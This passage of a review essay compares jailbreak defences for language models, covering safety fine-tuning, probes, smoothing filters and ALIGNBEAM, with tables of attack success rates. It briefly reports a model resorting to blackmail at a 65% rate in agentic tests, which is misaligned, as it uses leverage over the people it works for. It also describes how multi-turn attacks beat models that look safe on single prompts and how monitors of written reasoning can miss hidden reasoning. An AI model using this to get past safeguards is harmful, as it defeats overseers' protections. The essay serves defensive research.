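Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to safety training that covered too few settings. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without software tools, and they suspect that in other settings the model reverted to behavior learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Adding tool definitions to the training chats helped, even though the model never needed the tools. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, also helped. A large dataset of this kind reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

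These experiments concern an agent's own choices, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak. That training should fix the known jailbreak, but success on it would be little evidence that the model can resist the next one.

Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company seven months later, is less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training generalises well, but a developer can't assume that training on a new dataset will.

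Lindsey also gives a reason to develop internal signals. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This caution applies less directly to the probe in Anthropic's cascade, because detecting one well-defined kind of request is easier than describing any of the model's internal activity.

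Detectors also have coverage problems, as Fomin's tests on held-out datasets showed, so developers who move the safeguard from the weights to a detector still have to anticipate what attackers will do.

### Six defences on six open models

*Breaking the Assumptions* compared the effects of added defences and the model's own training. It tested six open models, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, on 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. The prompts were fluent role-plays, invented personas and hypotheticals. Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers, and three people checked some of its labels.

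Five of the six defences faced single prompts:

- SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt, with 10% of the characters changed.
- Erase-and-Check deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end and ran a safety filter on the remainder.
- Self-Denoised Smoothing hid 30% of the tokens, had the model fill the gaps, and took a vote over seven versions.
- Semantic Smoothing used seven rewrites of each prompt.
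- The perplexity filter used a window of 10 tokens.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
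| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

Self-Denoised Smoothing did best, but it lowered the mean by only 2.67 points. That average combines a large fall on Granite with a rise on Phi-4, and 43 of the method's 600 runs ended in errors. When the method hides part of a role-play and asks a model to restore it, the model often just reproduces the role-play.

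In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, more attacks succeeded with the defence than without it. The audit concludes that defences sometimes make models less safe. This is plausible for methods that alter the prompt, because a model may comply with a reworded request when it would have refused the original. However, five of the 11 increases occurred with Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter. These defences can only block prompts and cannot make a model comply, so the increases probably reflect chance differences between runs or errors in judging.

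The largest of the five was 11 points, on DeepSeek-R1. If chance alone can produce a change of that size, most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. The 14-point increase for SmoothLLM on Phi-4 would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, but the audit made 30 comparisons and didn't adjust for that. Granite's 28-point fall is much harder to attribute to chance.

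The models differed much more than the defences did. Undefended attack success rates ranged from 0% to 56% across models, while no defence moved the mean by more than 2.67 points. On these prompts, Qwen with no defence was safer than Granite with any of them. This is some evidence for the value of training, but the models also differ in size, developer and general ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate training's effect. Developers may also have trained the models on public jailbreaks like these. Even if they didn't, zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

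The ranking changed when attackers spread a request over four turns. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn prompt, complied in 75.7% of these conversations, compared with 34.9% for Qwen, 21% for Gemma and 5% for OLMo. Single-turn tests alone would have made all four models look equally safe.

The sixth defence, a monitor that added up a harm score after each turn, was active during these conversations. It raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful attacks and in 15.1% of the other conversations, so its alarms were worse than random. The overall success rate was 42.1%, but this doesn't show what the monitor prevented because the audit has no undefended results for the same conversations. If the alarms raised in 306 of the successful attacks had all come in time to stop the answer, the rate would have been 37%.

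The audit is also less varied than its total of 13,800 records suggests. The monitor accounts for 6,000 records. Another 3,000 come from running the perplexity filter at five thresholds on the same 100 prompts and six models, and 1,800 come from running Erase-and-Check at three depths.

The perplexity detector, a simplified version of Alon and Kamfonas's method, never triggered, yet a separate heuristic filtered 803 records. This makes the fall on Phi-4 hard to explain. The Erase-and-Check results are also puzzling, because the method should reject a prompt as soon as the filter flags one shortened version, but the audit counts 91 successful jailbreaks among records in which every version was unsafe.

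The audit didn't measure over-refusal on ordinary requests, and its attackers didn't adapt to the defences. Most importantly for the choice between training and internal signals, it tested mainly wrappers around the prompt, and no probes, gradients or other methods that read the model's hidden states. Its results are therefore not evidence against those methods.

### The dependence argument

Refusal counts and GradSafe's gradients both depend on safety training. A successful jailbreak is a case where that training failed, so these signals may fail on the same prompts.

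Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, use this argument against RAIN and three other methods that guide or revise the target model's output. They say all four methods rely on the model's own tendency towards safety, which fine-tuning for a specialised field has removed.

Wang and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B allow a rough check of the argument. GradSafe let 64% of all jailbreaks through. If it had caught successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks equally often, the attack success rate would have fallen from 23.7% to about 15%. It fell only to 22.4%, so GradSafe missed about 95% of the jailbreaks that worked. Gradient Cuff let through 27% of all jailbreaks, but about 62% of those that worked. These figures are averages over nine attacks and probably vary somewhat between runs, but both detectors were much weaker against jailbreaks that the model itself had failed to refuse.

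When a defender combines layers of protection, it matters whether they fail on the same jailbreaks. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of jailbreaks and a detector misses 20% of them. If the failures are independent, 2% of jailbreaks get past both. If the detector misses every jailbreak that succeeds against the model, 10% get past both and the detector has prevented no harmful answers. The defender therefore needs to know the detection rate on jailbreaks that succeed against the model without the detector, as well as the rate on all attempts.

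Probing for the separate harmfulness signal that Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in hidden states partly avoids this dependence. A model probably learns much of what makes a request harmful from ordinary text, before anyone trains it to refuse, so a probe for harmfulness can work even when counting refusals fails. But the signal stayed strong for only some kinds of jailbreak.

RAIN is also a partial counterexample, since it worked well on a large base model without safety fine-tuning. The model had to judge text accurately but didn't need to be trained to refuse. ALIGNBEAM's main comparison of defences doesn't include RAIN, so it doesn't measure how well RAIN works on models with weak refusals.

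Even when detection doesn't depend on safety training, correcting the answer can. SafeNudge helped much less on an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B than on the safety-trained one, and the search through prompt embeddings was less successful on Gemma 3 1B than on the other models. A stock refusal avoids this problem because the program supplies it instead of the model. A harmfulness probe with a stock refusal is therefore the combination that relies least on safety training, while a refusal count followed by another attempt from the same model relies on it most.

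### Models with weak refusals

ALIGNBEAM addresses models whose refusals are already weak. It borrows the opening words of an answer from a second, safety-trained model, called the anchor. Unlike SafeDecoding, it works when the two models divide text into different tokens. At each of the first few steps, it takes the anchor's 50 most likely tokens, converts them to text and finds the matching tokens in the target's vocabulary. For each match it computes

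f = α · p_anchor + (1 − α) · p_target

and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With α = 0.5, a token such as "Sorry" that has a probability of 80% in the anchor and 4% in the target gets 42%. If "Sure" has 2% in the anchor and 60% in the target, it gets 31%, so the answer is more likely to begin with a refusal. By default, the program prepares three openings of six tokens each, lets the target finish all three answers, and has a small judge model choose the safest.

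The table shows the share of plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench that each of four models refused. Refusals were identified using a list of refusal phrases. The anchor was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Target model | Alone | With ALIGNBEAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without safety training | 16.9% | 90.8% |
| Medical model | 34.5% | 88.5% |
| Finance model | 28.1% | 91.1% |
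| Mathematics model | 11.5% | 76.4% |

Chawla and colleagues say the three specialised models lost their safety through domain training, but they didn't test the models before that training. The medical and finance models refused more than plain Llama did, and the paper's appendix states that the mathematics model never learned to refuse. The low refusal rates show that specialised models can be unsafe, but not how much safety the specialisation removed. As evidence of the loss, they rely on earlier work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, which they say found that 100 harmless training examples can substantially reduce refusals.

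Borrowed openings helped much less against disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, the average refusal rate over five models rose by 1.5 points, and the finance model's rate fell from 42.7% to 33.2%. Chawla and colleagues attribute that fall to refusals worded differently from the phrases on their list, and say the answers scored as safer under the benchmark's own judge. But in their table, the judge's score also fell, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

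These experiments do not show how test-time protection compares with safety fine-tuning. A direct comparison would test four versions of one base model: unprotected, safety-trained, guarded by a detector, and both safety-trained and guarded. ALIGNBEAM's comparison on Llama-3.1-8B includes several test-time defences but no safety-trained copy, while *Breaking the Assumptions* compares entirely different models.

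Google DeepMind came closer to a direct comparison in its Gemini tests, although it used the filter on one version and the training on a later one. Both safeguards worked against random-token attacks but did little against attacks written in ordinary sentences, so on that evidence, using both would have added little over using either alone.

### Over-refusal

A service can loosen a detector for toxicologists and tighten it for children while using the same model weights for both. This is an advantage over fine-tuning, which normally gives all users the same tendency to refuse. But a detector that only blocks answers can't reverse the model's own refusals, and its false alarms add to them. If a model wrongly refuses 5% of harmless but sensitive questions and a detector blocks 3% of the rest, nearly 8% of these harmless questions go unanswered.

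Changing an adjustable setting also doesn't always change over-refusal. Chawla and colleagues present α as a way to trade safety against usefulness, but wrong refusals on the hardest OR-Bench prompts stayed near 20% at every value because they came from the anchor's own tendency to refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B, ALIGNBEAM raised these refusals from 11% to 22%. The rate was about 35% with Llama Guard, which also stopped more of the harmful requests. Forcing a fixed opening onto each answer gave a rate of 24% and slightly more refusals of harmful requests than ALIGNBEAM. This makes the second model look less necessary, although a phrase list can count an answer as a refusal when it apologises and then complies.

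### Who can remove each safeguard

A user of a hosted model can't remove its safety fine-tuning or its test-time detector. A customer who fine-tunes the model through the provider's API may weaken its refusals, even by accident, but can't switch off a detector that runs on the provider's servers. A harmfulness probe may keep working on the customer's version, since the signal survived fine-tuning in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The provider should still check the probe's threshold on each new version, because changing the weights can shift its scores.

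A detector protects a model only if whoever runs the model chooses to keep the detector on. Once the weights are public, anyone can download them and run the model without it, which takes no training or skill. Safety fine-tuning is part of the weights, so a person who wants harmful answers has to find a jailbreak or train the refusals away, though neither is very difficult.

### Choosing a combination

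An API provider can use every kind of safeguard and has good reason to combine them. Safety fine-tuning should come first, with varied settings and examples that explain the reasons for good behaviour. A probe can then check every exchange with almost no extra compute and pass suspicious ones to a separate classifier, which tends to make different mistakes. If both flag an exchange as harmful, a stock refusal is the most dependable response. When a new jailbreak appears, the provider can retrain the probe first and add the same examples to the next round of fine-tuning. Methods that need ten or more extra answers take too much compute to run on all traffic, but they may be useful for the small share with ambiguous probe scores.

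A host that runs open weights should put most of its effort into choosing the model, and should test candidates with both single prompts and attacks spread over several turns. If it then fine-tunes the model for medicine or finance, it should measure refusals before and after. If refusals have fallen, adding safety examples to the training data is the obvious first remedy, because borrowing an anchor's opening words makes generation take about two to five times as much compute. The host also has access to hidden states, so it can train a probe on jailbreaks that succeeded against its own model. But software for running probes in a serving engine is still immature, so a small guard model may be more practical for now.

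A developer without access to a model's internals depends on the provider's safety training and can add only checks on text. The most useful addition is probably a guard model that reads both the request and the answer. Using a fresh instance of the target model as the judge is simpler to set up, but the target's weaknesses may also affect its verdict.

For long or heavily disguised requests, Xu and colleagues offer a slower agent that gathers evidence from the prompt and writes a risk report for the target model. They recommend a single pass with a guard model when delay matters more. Voting over altered copies is harder to justify because it multiplies the computation needed for each answer and gave no consistent protection against fluent jailbreaks in the audit. The developer should repeat the tests regularly, since the provider can change the model behind an API without changing anything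 the developer can inspect.
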